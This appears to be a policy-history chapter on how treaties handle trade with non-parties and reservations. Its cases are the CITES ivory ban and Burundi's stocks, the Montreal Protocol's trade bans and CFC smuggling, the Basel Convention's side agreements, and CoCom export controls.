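Traders also stockpiled ivory because Japan's new import law had cut them off from their main customer, and some rushed ivory out of Africa because they expected low quotas. But the amnesty's lenient registration and distant deadline made it much less risky to hold illegal tusks.

Illegal exports continued, and the secretariat estimated that at least 300 tonnes left Africa illegally in 1986, much of it through Burundi and the Emirates. That year African states exported 188.5 tonnes under the quotas, and Burundi sent its registered 89.5 tonnes to Belgium. Stocks already held by Somalia and Sudan, both parties, supplied 72 percent of the tusks exported under quota.

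Some traders looked for a product that the new rules did not cover. Hong Kong did not treat carved ivory as a recognisable elephant product and required no CITES papers for it. By 1987 at least one well-known illegal dealer was moving Chinese carvers to Dubai and Taiwan, where light carving would be enough for a tusk to enter Hong Kong legally.

### The stock that Burundi could not sell

Burundi's government soon broke its promise. In late 1986 a shipment of 26 tonnes of ivory left the country for Singapore without CITES papers, and illegal trade continued on a large scale, according to CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi and Djibouti* (1989). Policy changed only after a coup in September 1987. The new government banned the ivory trade that November and joined CITES in August 1988.

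By then officials had found another 84 tonnes of ivory in the country. That was nearly as much as the amnesty had cleared, so traders had restocked in little more than a year, unless owners had held tusks back in 1986. The government had confiscated 27.8 tonnes because traders had imported them after the ban. The other 56 tonnes were private property, and the government believed it could not seize them because traders had imported them under valid licences.

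In early 1989 the Standing Committee allowed Burundi to sell the confiscated part of its ivory if the money went to conservation. Burundi invited bids in June, just after the United States and the European Community had banned ivory imports, and nobody made an offer. A few months later the parties voted to ban the commercial ivory trade.

In 1991 Burundi tried another way to sell its ivory. Its government said that it had now confiscated the whole stock and would export it under CITES's exemption for "pre-Convention" specimens, meaning those acquired before the treaty applied to them, since Burundi had not been a party when the tusks arrived. The secretariat objected because, as it explained in CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (2004), the country of origin also matters under a 1985 resolution. A re-exporting state should issue a certificate only if, when the specimen was acquired, the species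 was unlisted or the country of origin was outside the treaty or had a reservation. The elephant had been listed since 1976, and the likely countries of origin, Zaire and Tanzania, had joined in 1976 and 1980. The resolution was not binding, but other parties were unlikely to accept papers that did not comply with it, and Burundi cancelled the sale.

In 2004 the tusks were still in Bujumbura, and the traders were suing the state for their value. In its own submission to the Standing Committee, also titled *Ivory Stocks in Burundi* (2004), Burundi claimed that it had joined CITES because CITES officials assured it that it could sell the stock, as Singapore had done. The secretariat suggested that donors might buy the ivory and destroy it, but doubted that any would pay for tusks stolen from Burundi's neighbours.

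Burundi had reason to feel unfairly treated, since its government had changed and it had stored the ivory instead of smuggling it out. But it had already used the amnesty once, and a second amnesty would have given traders in other non-parties good reason to expect a third.

### The ban and its seven reservations

At Lausanne in October 1989, the parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I by 76 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions. The ban took effect on 18 January 1990. Several southern African states had opposed it because they considered their herds well managed and wanted to earn money from them. They had argued for keeping at least their own elephants in Appendix II, and had described in CITES *Doc. 7.43.4* the joint system they were setting up to sell ivory.

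Botswana, Malawi, South Africa, Zambia, Zimbabwe, China and the United Kingdom (on behalf of Hong Kong) entered reservations to the 1989 ban, according to the list a minister gave the British parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 01 February 1990 vol 166 c306W*, 1990). As with other CITES reservations, the exemption was of little use without a large buyer among the exempt states and non-parties.

Japan, which accounted for an estimated 40 to 75 percent of world ivory consumption, could have been that buyer. British officials warned in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Trade of rare and endangered species in Hong Kong* (1989) that if the African producers entered reservations, Japan might do the same and leave "a gaping loophole". Instead, Japan supported the listing and entered no reservation. Of the other six, only China had a domestic market large enough to help the African producers, according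 to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Hong Kong and the ivory trade* (1990).

Hong Kong's exemption was narrower than the others. It lasted six months and covered only the re-export of ivory that dealers already held legally, while imports remained banned. It was meant to let dealers sell their stocks, which by then came to about 670 tonnes. Hong Kong had registered less than 180 tonnes of tusks in 1986. Some of the growth came from the amnesty, because much of Burundi's registered ivory had gone on from Belgium to Hong Kong. The conservation group WWF found that only 53 percent of the 670 tonnes had permits and a traceable origin.

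The United Kingdom had already held a reservation for Hong Kong on the elephant's Appendix II listing, from February 1977 to July 1978, according to the listing history in Conservation Action Trust's *CITES elephant trophy hunting quotas 2017* (2017). The same history has an entry for Hong Kong on 18 July 1990, the day the later exemption was due to end.

The minister told parliament that no ivory had left Hong Kong under the exemption by 1 February 1990. But after the ban took effect, dealers moved stocks to South Korea and Taiwan, both outside the treaty. According to the law journal article *Problems Related to the Convention on the International Trade in Endangered Species* (1996), these places then served as bases for illegal sales to Japan and China. The end of the exemption did not bring tusks already in a non-party back under control, so a temporary reservation can have a lasting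 effect.

Singapore, which had no reservation, announced that it would apply the ban only to ivory acquired after it joined the treaty in 1986. Other holders of stocks argued that a ban on selling tusks they had bought lawfully would be retroactive. Sands and Bedecarré reject this, because the ban applied only to future sales and left past purchases lawful. They add that any prudent dealer in a listed species knew the parties might move it to Appendix I. Sands had helped to write WWF's legal opinion on the question, so he was not a neutral observer. The argument about prudence is weaker for the stocks registered in 1986, because the parties had invited their owners to bring them into legal trade only three years before the ban.

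### Prices and poaching after the ban

Ivory prices began to fall before the treaty ban took effect. In Zaire they peaked in June 1989, when the American and European import bans became public. By December, dealers in Hong Kong were cutting prices by 30 to 40 percent. National decisions in the main consumer markets therefore started the fall, although traders may also have expected the treaty ban to follow.

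The effect on elephants is harder to establish. Richard Leakey, the head of Kenya's wildlife service, blamed Hong Kong's reservation for a rise in poaching. He said poachers had killed 30 to 40 elephants in Kenya between mid-January and mid-February 1990, compared with 60 in the previous six months. That is three or four times the earlier monthly rate, but a single month is weak evidence, and Hong Kong had exported nothing for at least the first half of that month. Poachers may have acted because they expected sales.

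*Systematic review of the impact of restrictive wildlife trade measures on conservation* (Hiller and ’t Sas‐Rolfes, 2024) examined 46 studies relevant to southern Africa, only six of which assessed how Appendix I listings affect wild populations. Several found that elephant poaching fell in the short term after 1989. In one of them, Lemieux and Clark concluded that the ban reversed the overall decline in African elephants between 1989 and 2007, except in countries with unregulated ivory markets. Others found that poaching persisted and then rose markedly from 1998 where corruption, civil unrest or poor wildlife management was widespread.

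The disagreement is mainly about how much the ban contributed to the early improvement. At the time, campaigns in the United States, Europe and Japan were making people ashamed to buy ivory. African governments were also spending more to stop poachers, with some success before the Lausanne vote. No comparable elephant population was untouched by these changes, so their effects are hard to separate.

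Critics of the ban add that its effect on price can reverse. Reducing legal supply does little harm while demand is falling, but it drives up the illegal price if demand recovers. One study in the review, by Zhou and colleagues, found this pattern in China, where the restricted supply and a crackdown on smuggling in 2011–2012 raised illegal prices and accelerated poaching. Another estimate suggested that the ban halved the potential economic contribution of Botswana's elephants over 15 years, which matters if that income gives people a reason to protect the animals.

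The ban probably helped while demand was falling, and it worked better where governments controlled their own markets. Prices fell sharply before January 1990, which counts against giving the treaty listing all the credit.

### What papers a non-party must show

Article X of the treaty, which covers trade with non-parties, lets a party accept "comparable documentation" from a non-party's authorities if it "substantially conforms" with the treaty's permits. It does not specify who counts as an authority or how much the papers must prove. In the early 1980s, a party that made few checks could buy ivory from Burundi with papers that did not show how the tusks had left their country of origin.

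The parties have since narrowed this discretion through resolutions, now combined in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)*. A non-party's export document should identify the species, certify its origin and carry the stamp and signature of a competent authority. It should also state that a scientific institution found that the export would not harm the species. If re-exported goods came from a party, the document should give the number and date of the original export permit, or the reason for omitting them.

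Parties should accept a non-party's papers only if the non-party reported the details of its authorities less than two years earlier, unless the secretariat has more recent information. The same conditions apply to goods in transit, even between two non-parties. Parties should allow trade with non-parties in wild specimens of Appendix I species only in special cases that benefit conservation or the specimens' welfare, and only after consulting the secretariat.

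These conditions would have stopped most of Burundi's ivory at a party's border. Its dealers could not have supplied permit numbers from Zaire or Tanzania, because no such permits existed. The transit rule would also have stopped ivory bound for another non-party if it passed through a party's port. But the resolution only makes recommendations, and a non-party with its own elephants could still certify smuggled tusks as local. In 1985 traders were already sending ivory to Japan with Uganda and Rwanda named as its origin, although both had very few elephants left.

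Wider membership has probably done more to close the route. CITES had 103 parties around the time of the ban, 128 in early 1995 and 185 by 2025. Burundi, Singapore and South Korea have joined and the United Arab Emirates has returned, which leaves Taiwan as the main former ivory hub outside the treaty. It is uncertain how much trade still passed through non-parties as their number fell. CITES's *How to Improve the Effectiveness of the Convention* (1997) reports that in 1996 consultants reviewing the treaty listed the question for further study.

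The illegal ivory trade continued after these places joined. A report for the parties' 2019 meeting, quoted in CITES's *SC71 Doc. 11*, ranked China and Hong Kong highest for the average number of ivory seizures. Seizure numbers partly reflect how hard officials look, but the report also described a trade in large quantities. Legal domestic sales created another gap, because shops could mix smuggled ivory with old stock. In 2016, during what *Ivory Towers* (Kitade and Nishino, 2017) calls the worst poaching crisis in three decades, the parties recommended closing domestic markets that contribute to poaching or illegal trade.

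The southern African states later got part of what they had sought through their reservations, with the other parties' consent. The parties moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe back to Appendix II under strict limits and approved a one-off sale of government ivory in 2008. China and Japan bought the tusks for about $15.5 million, according to the American government factsheet *CITES Elephant Conservation*. Unlike in 1986, the secretariat checked the legal origin, weight and number of the tusks before they left Africa and inspected the shipments on arrival.

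## The Montreal Protocol and the Basel Convention: bans on trade with non-parties

CITES lets its parties trade with non-parties that provide comparable documents. The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted in September 1987, instead bars its parties from trading the listed chemicals with non-parties. It also prohibits reservations.

The best known of these chemicals are the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, stable and non-toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and break down, releasing chlorine that destroys the ozone shielding the earth from ultraviolet radiation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so cutting production in one country does not reduce the damage if the same production moves to another.

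The original treaty covered five CFCs and three halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Parties had to halve their CFC production and consumption from 1986 levels by 1998. At later meetings, they brought the deadlines forward, requiring rich countries to stop almost entirely by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010.

### No reservations, but two ways to opt out

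Article 18 of the *Montreal Protocol* (1987) prohibits reservations. States still have some choice about later changes, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. A faster schedule for a chemical already on the list is an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after adoption. In theory a majority can impose an adjustment, but in practice the parties decide by consensus. Adding a new chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the parties that ratify it.

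A government can therefore avoid controls on a new chemical by doing nothing, whereas under CITES doing nothing means accepting a new listing. But a government that avoids the controls can face the restrictions on trade with non-parties, because Article 4(9) treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not agreed to. By late 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment of 1990 and 72 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992. Many states were thus parties for the main CFCs and non-parties for the chemicals added later.

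The other way to opt out is to object to the agreed list of products containing CFCs that parties may not import. A party that objects to the list does not have to apply the ban. Such an objection is very close to a reservation, although the treaty forbids reservations.

### What Article 4 bans

The dates below come from the OECD study and from the current clause, UNEP's *Article 4*, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes.

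| Chemicals | Ban on trade with non-parties |
|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Imports from January 1990, exports from January 1993 |
| Other CFCs and two solvents | Both from August 1993 |
| HBFCs, a minor group containing bromine | Both from June 1995 |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Both within a year of the 1997 amendment's entry into force |
| HCFCs, milder substitutes for CFCs | Both from January 2004 |
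| HFCs, later substitutes that warm the climate | Both from January 2033 |

The original 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol required only developing-country parties to stop exporting to non-parties (UNEP, *Article 4*). Industrial countries could continue exporting, but the treaty's formula for consumption gave them a reason to stop. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-party would then have a calculated consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 70. If its limit was 80 tonnes, it would have had to cut production or persuade its customer to join. The London amendment replaced this arrangement with an export ban for all parties.

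The list of products that contain CFCs or halons took effect in May 1992, and parties had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. The list covers six groups, including vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators, spray cans and fire extinguishers. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals added in 1990 and 1992, because those chemicals were due to be phased out before such bans could take effect.

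The drafters also considered goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards and frozen food. In 1993 the treaty's technical panel advised against a ban, and the parties agreed. The panel reasoned that a solvent may leave no trace in the finished product and that testing for tiny residues would cost far more than it was worth.

Article 4 also aims to keep non-parties from building their own industries. Parties must discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies, credits or insurance for exports of plants that make them. Equipment for recycling or replacing the chemicals is exempt. These rules limit *e* in the leakage formula, the outsiders' ability to expand production when the price rises.

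### The exemption for outsiders that comply

A state with a political objection to joining the Montreal Protocol can still avoid the trade ban, but it must accept the same cuts as parties. Under Article 4(8), parties may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties decides that that state fully complies with the treaty's controls and has supplied the data to show it. The 1987 text allowed only imports from such a state, while the current one also allows exports to it.

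An archived government memo from the Global Atmosphere Division shows how this worked in 1993. States that had neither ratified the London amendment nor submitted the data by 12 May would count as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment added. Those that wanted the exemption had to report full compliance and submit figures by 31 March. The May date was probably chosen because a ratification takes effect after 90 days, just in time for the August ban.

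The exemption also makes the treaty easier to defend under trade law. World Trade Organization rules generally require a member to treat the same product alike whichever member it comes from, so a WTO member outside the protocol could complain of discrimination. According to the OECD study, no state had done so by 1997. The parties could have answered that they were penalising states for how they handled the chemicals rather than for staying outside the protocol, since a non-party that complied with its controls could keep trading.

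### Barrett's argument: why a trade ban makes states join

A government that stays outside an environmental treaty can benefit from other countries' cuts without making any itself. Barrett (2000) argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions changed this incentive for the ozone layer. When members refuse to trade with non-members, each state prefers to join if enough others have joined. The OECD study calls this an "accelerator factor", because each new member shrinks the market open to non-members.

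A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a ban would reach trade worth *v* a year to a state, and members account for a share *m* of the world market. Staying out then costs the state about *v·m*. If joining costs *k*, the state gains by joining once

m > k / v

With *v* at 10 and *k* at 6, the state joins when members hold more than 60 percent of the market. Below that share, staying out is the better choice, so a treaty with few members can remain small while one with many can become universal. A payment of 3 to cover half the cost of joining lowers the threshold to 30 percent. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

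Members must also be willing to carry out the threat, even though they would lose trade too. Barrett thinks leakage made the threat credible. Without a ban, production would move to outsiders and undo the members' cuts, so refusing to trade served the members' own interests. As membership grows, members should also lose less trade by refusing, because fewer of their customers and suppliers are outside. Barrett's case does not depend on this second point. When only a few small outsiders remain, members also have less reason to refuse, because less production can leak to them unless they can expand quickly.

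In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) calls the trade restriction the Montreal Protocol's main incentive and says that the parties never had to impose it. The second claim is too strong for trade in the chemicals themselves, because the import ban on the main CFCs took effect in January 1990, while South Korea, India and China were still non-parties. But by 1997 only 24 states, with about 120 million people between them, remained non-parties. None was a significant producer or consumer, so the ban had little trade left to restrict.

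### South Korea, India and China

South Korea's decision to join in 1992 fits Barrett's argument best. The country was nearly able to ignore the ban on the chemicals, because its output had risen from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990. Early estimates of the cost of switching were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

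Much of that threat came from the clause on goods made with CFCs, since manufacturers used CFCs to clean electronic parts. The parties dropped the idea as unworkable a year after South Korea joined, so the clause seems to have influenced South Korea before anyone had established whether customs officers could apply it.

India and China had smaller export interests and more people who did not yet own a refrigerator. Both said they would join only if rich countries paid enough of the cost. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of giving up the chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million for 1991–1993, with another $80 million to allow for India and China. *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (Inside Climate News) reports that India had been planning to expand CFC production. India joined in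 1992 as its potential export market shrank and the payments were promised.

The timing suggests that the trade ban alone was not enough. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined between 1987 and the London meeting, although the ban in Article 4 was already public. Membership then grew quickly. The OECD study concludes that the fund brought in the two largest countries, and that the shrinking outside market then made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else, as the threshold calculation would predict. Barrett (2000) argues instead that payments alone add almost nothing to the cooperation states can sustain, but that the fund's payments made it fair to threaten poor countries with sanctions over a problem those countries had barely caused.

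Developing countries also received ten extra years for their cuts, and some used them to expand consumption. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the harm each does to ozone, rose from 46,600 to 90,900 tonnes in China and from 2,390 to 7,000 tonnes in India. The combined growth equalled about 6 percent of the reductions in the United States, the European Union and Japan. Much of it would probably have happened without the treaty, so the figure is not a leakage rate. It does show that the parties gained members partly by temporarily allowing the growth they were trying to prevent among non-parties.

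Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman link regional trade deals to faster ratification of the ozone treaties. Some of these deals explicitly require their members to comply with the Montreal Protocol, so some of the effect of trade incentives may have come from the deals rather than from Article 4.

### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

A common objection to Barrett's account is that CFCs were easy to replace, in which case *k* was small and hardly any threat was necessary. Replacing them did not look easy in 1987, when American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs a year, $128 billion worth of installed equipment depended on them, and industries insisted that they had no affordable alternative. Later case studies found that many American firms had switched faster or more cheaply than predicted.

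The treaty itself helped make substitutes cheap. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, finds that the limits on CFCs triggered a substantial increase in research and innovation on alternatives. This is evidence against the idea that companies already had alternatives ready and governments merely ratified the result. Falling costs probably help explain why late joiners found membership easy, but they explain less about South Korea, which joined after receiving high cost estimates.

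Another explanation is that the largest producers wanted the treaty. DuPont, the leading American maker of CFCs, announced in October 1986 that it could sell large volumes of substitutes within five years, given the right incentives. Barrett (2008) acknowledges that CFC producers were best placed to make replacements, and that the treaty opened a market for these while closing the market for CFCs.

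DuPont's interests were more complicated, however. In 1989 it expected methods that use no fluorocarbons, such as cleaning with water, to replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it expected 49 percent. Much of the old market was therefore moving to products that a fluorocarbon company did not sell.

Producers' support and the size of the benefit help explain why the United States joined early. Barrett (2008) notes that ozone loss threatened to cause many deaths from skin cancer, while substitutes cost little by comparison. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, quotes President Reagan's statement on ratifying the protocol, which mentions the Senate's unanimous approval. The United States did not need the threat of trade penalties to take part. The penalties mattered more for countries that expected to gain less or pay more, where they worked together with the fund.

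### Hydrofluorocarbons and the ban due in 2033

The parties faced a similar problem with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali amendment of 2016 added them to the treaty and took effect in January 2019. Its trade clauses do not take effect until 1 January 2033, according to the United Nations' *Amendement au Protocole de Montréal*, and a United Nations (2017) notice adds that at least 70 parties must have ratified the amendment by then.

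Ratifications passed that number long ago. *Malta joins global effort against climate change*, published by the IIR, an intergovernmental body for refrigeration, reports that Malta became the 172nd country to ratify in December 2025. The protocol has 198 parties, so about 26 would have faced the ban on HFC trade if it had applied then.

Most states thus accepted the controls at least seven years before they could lose any trade by refusing. This weakens the case that a trade ban must already be in force to attract members. The threat of a future ban may still have mattered, because a company that builds an air-conditioner factory has to consider its export markets in 2033. Governments also knew from experience that the ozone treaty paid for compliance and that its bans took effect on schedule.

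### CFC smuggling in the 1990s

Article 4 cannot stop leakage among the parties. In the mid-1990s, owners of old refrigerators and car air conditioners in rich countries still needed CFCs to refill them, and new supplies were becoming scarce and expensive. Factories in developing countries could legally continue to produce CFCs, and factories in rich countries could produce up to 15 percent of their baseline output for developing countries' needs.

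Smugglers used these lawful flows as cover. They could label new CFCs as recycled, since the limits did not apply to recycled material, or declare a cargo as in transit to a developing country and unload it on the way. The OECD study gives an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year and repeats a remark in *The Economist* that for a time only cocaine had been worth more than CFCs on the streets of Miami.

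That quantity was about half of the European Union's remaining consumption in 1994. But even if every smuggled tonne was extra production, the smuggling offset less than 3 percent of the reductions that the United States, the European Union and Japan had made since 1986. The estimate is uncertain because nobody counts smuggled cylinders directly, and some may have contained old stock.

Russia was a particular worry because it continued large-scale production after its deadline. Barrett (2000) writes that an implicit threat to restrict trade brought Russia into compliance. The effect was not immediate, since Russia was in breach in 1996 and expected to be again in 1997. However, from July 1996 it limited its exports to developing-country parties and members of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

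In 1997 the parties closed some of the gaps. They required every party to license imports and exports of the chemicals, which lets officials compare the two countries' records of a shipment. Under UNEP's *Article 4A*, a party that cannot stop production by its deadline must also ban exports of used and recycled stock, unless the stock is to be destroyed. The parties rejected a stronger proposal to ban trade with parties that failed to set up a licensing system. IISD, a research institute that follows the negotiations, reports that a working group discussed illegal trade again in 2026.

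### CFC-11 from eastern China

Scientists discovered a more serious breach only because they measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that annual world emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production by then, and old foam and equipment could not easily explain the increase.

Lundberg and colleagues cite a study by Rigby, Park, Saito and others (2019) that traced much of the new CFC-11 to China. The researchers combined readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with wind models to locate the source of the gas. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source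 of the remainder was unclear because the stations could not detect emissions from much of the rest of the world.

China was a party, and so was nearly every country that could have bought the gas or the foam, so a ban on trade with non-parties had almost no trade to block. Chinese authorities began a campaign of factory inspections in 2018, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their level before the rise. Exposure and national enforcement ended the breach within about two years of its discovery, but it had already lasted several years.

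### Basel: a ban with an exit

The Basel Convention on hazardous waste (1989) has a similar rule. Under Article 4(5), a party may not allow exports of hazardous or other controlled waste to a non-party, or imports from one. But Article 11 lets parties make separate agreements, including with non-parties, provided that these do not weaken the environmentally sound management of waste that the convention requires. Two governments can make such an agreement themselves and need only notify the secretariat, whereas the Montreal exemption depends on a decision by all the parties about the non-party's conduct.

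The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but never ratified it. It still trades controlled waste for recycling and recovery with other OECD members under an OECD decision, and it has bilateral agreements with Canada and Mexico. Other agreements let a few developing countries send waste to the United States for treatment. American firms therefore keep access to their most convenient partners, and the ban gives the United States little reason to join. In the threshold calculation, the side agreements reduce *v*, the trade that a state loses by staying out.

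The ban still restricts American waste exports to most developing countries, which have no such agreement. That may be a reasonable compromise if the main aim is to keep waste out of countries that cannot handle it safely, but it works much less well as a way to press every country to join.

From January 2021, the Basel Convention's controls covered most mixed and dirty plastic waste, while clean, sorted plastic for recycling stayed largely free of them. Trade in the newly controlled plastic between the United States, a non-party, and any party required an Article 11 agreement. OECD countries could not agree to copy the new rules for non-hazardous plastic, so each member applies its own law. The United States and Canada made a separate arrangement in October 2020 that kept their trade open.

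According to American trade statistics, the United States exported roughly half a million tonnes of plastic scrap a year in 2021 and 2022, about half the 2018 level. Canada was the largest buyer. The new rules can explain only part of the decline, because China had closed its market to most plastic waste in 2018 and exports were already falling. Customs codes also do not separate clean plastic from dirty, so it is not possible to tell from the totals how much of the remaining trade the convention would have restricted.

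Some advisers want a plastics treaty to follow the Montreal Protocol more closely. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements*, a survey of such clauses, suggests that negotiators consider a complete ban on imports of plastic raw materials, finished products and waste from non-parties.

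## CoCom and Wassenaar: members' exceptions and sales through neutral countries

The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist states through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which existed from 1949 to 1994 and was not based on a treaty. A member that wanted to sell an embargoed item asked the others for an exception rather than entering a reservation, and any one of them could veto it. Countries outside the committee were harder to deal with, because some of them made advanced goods and could also resell what they bought from members.

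### A gentlemen's agreement

CoCom's founders may never have written their agreement down. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, describes it as most likely a "gentlemen's agreement" to follow rules that all members had accepted. CoCom began work in January 1950 with seven countries. By 1953 it had 15 members, consisting of Japan and most of NATO. Spain and Australia joined later.

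CoCom's members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, and the committee could not punish anyone. Governments also kept its work secret. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because ministers would then have to defend the embargo in public.

At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion. By 1955 aid had fallen to $2.0 billion and the trade had grown to $2.5 billion. An American law threatened to end aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but no country ever lost aid under it. CoCom continued after this leverage weakened, probably because its members agreed on the basic aim. Even French officials, who criticised CoCom most, accepted the need to keep weapons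 from communist states.

CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 149 by 1976.

Adding or removing an item required unanimity. In a 1987 study, a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, objected to requiring unanimity for removals. In the chapter *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, it argued that a single objection could keep a control in place after the other members had stopped believing in it. Those members might then enforce it carelessly, in effect creating an unrecorded exemption.

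### How often members asked, and who asked most

CoCom applied different levels of control to goods on its industrial list, according to another chapter of the 1987 study, the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The most advanced items fell under a general embargo, and selling one required every member's approval. For some less advanced goods, the exporting government only had to notify the committee 30 days before shipment. At the lowest level, each government decided for itself and reported monthly statistics.

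Members' representatives met in Paris every week to consider requests for exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* gives the results for four years:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | American requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 |
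| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 |

The committee refused 101 requests in these years, but none from the United States, which had the strictest national controls and asked for the most exceptions. In 1977 the United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests that failed.

Other governments suspected that Washington was holding up their companies while its own got into the market first. The Academies' panel looked for evidence of this on its visits to Europe and Asia and found none. A simpler explanation is that computers made up most of the value of approved exceptions, and American companies were often the preferred or only suppliers. But American officials did cause long delays. The committee's rules called for an answer within 18 days, with extensions, and some of the officials responsible did not know about the deadlines.

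The low refusal rate makes the embargo look weaker than it was. A company first had to persuade its own government to support the sale, so many doubtful cases never reached the committee in Paris. Applicants also withdrew requests, and some of them may have expected a refusal. In 1976 the withdrawn requests were worth $187 million, more than the $162 million the committee approved. Even so, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, far more than inflation can explain.

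A member could also go ahead after a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception". This was CoCom's closest equivalent to a reservation, because a government could invoke it on its own, although it covered one sale rather than a whole category. Governments used it only about 12 times in 30 years. They had less conspicuous options, such as settling a difficult case directly with other governments, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

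After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, CoCom stopped granting exceptions to the general embargo for Soviet buyers. Eastern European buyers remained eligible.

### A lighter rule for China

China had been a target of the embargo from the start, and for several years during and after the Korean War the controls on it were stricter than those on the Soviet Union. By the late 1970s Western governments were debating whether to treat it more leniently. West German officials feared that special treatment for China might cause CoCom to disintegrate, and French officials thought it would make a mockery of the security interests behind the embargo.

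In 1985 CoCom's members accepted an American proposal to relax the rules for China. Each government could now approve sales to China of equipment in 27 categories, up to agreed technical limits, without consulting the others. Officials called these limits the "China Green Line". The United States had earlier made most of the requests for sales to the Soviet Union, and it became the main applicant for exceptions for China as well.

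CoCom survived the change. Every member had agreed to it, so no company gained a legal advantage over its foreign competitors, as it would have if only its own government had opted out. A common relaxation still creates a risk of diversion, but CoCom had judged that the goods below the line mattered less. The members could also disagree later about how to use their freedom. After the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989, the United States restricted its own licences for China.

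### Computers by way of South Africa

In November 1983, West German and Swedish authorities stopped parts of a large American computer system on their way to the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the equipment had travelled legally from New York to South Africa, where it passed through a series of owners. The export to South Africa broke no CoCom rule. South Africa was outside CoCom but was not a target of the embargo, and a CoCom subcommittee later classed it among countries that shared the group's aims but lacked adequate controls.

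Part of the shipment was on a Swedish container ship due to stop in Hamburg for seven hours. American officials warned their West German colleagues only a day before it arrived. Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* reports that a judge refused to issue a search warrant because the evidence was too thin, but an appeals panel reversed him as the ship's departure approached. More of the equipment had reached the Swedish port of Helsingborg, where officials held it an hour before it was due to leave, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1983). The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reports that South African police then opened an investigation alongside the American one.

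Sweden was neutral and not a CoCom member, but it helped to stop the shipment. The export licence had not prevented it, because the buyer named on the licence was in a permitted country. The shipment was stopped because two governments acted on a tip-off within hours.

Diverters did not always need to go through a non-member country. Time also reported on a West German businessman whom officials had put on a list of forbidden customers in 1981. He then used a firm he controlled to buy two advanced minicomputers from the manufacturer's West German subsidiary, and the machines later went missing.

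### American re-export licences

The United States tried to control its goods even after they left the country. Under its re-export controls, a French company that had bought an American machine under licence needed US government permission to sell it on to another country. The controls could also cover foreign products that contained American parts or were made using American technology. No other CoCom member controlled its exports in this way. The foreign direct product rule, which the United States now applies to advanced chips, rests on the same claim to control goods abroad.

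Foreign companies seem to have widely ignored the requirement to apply before re-exporting. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* found that American companies and their foreign affiliates made about 90 percent of re-export applications by value, though sales within company groups made up only an estimated 30 to 40 percent of American exports. If independent foreign buyers had complied at the same rate, they would have filed many more applications.

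A French buyer of American goods needed a French licence to resell a CoCom-listed item to the Soviet Union, so the American re-export licence often duplicated an existing control. The American licence mattered more in countries without comparable controls, but there the United States depended on local officials to enforce a rule that their governments might not recognise. Switzerland was unusual in requiring its companies to follow the rules of the country that had supplied the goods.

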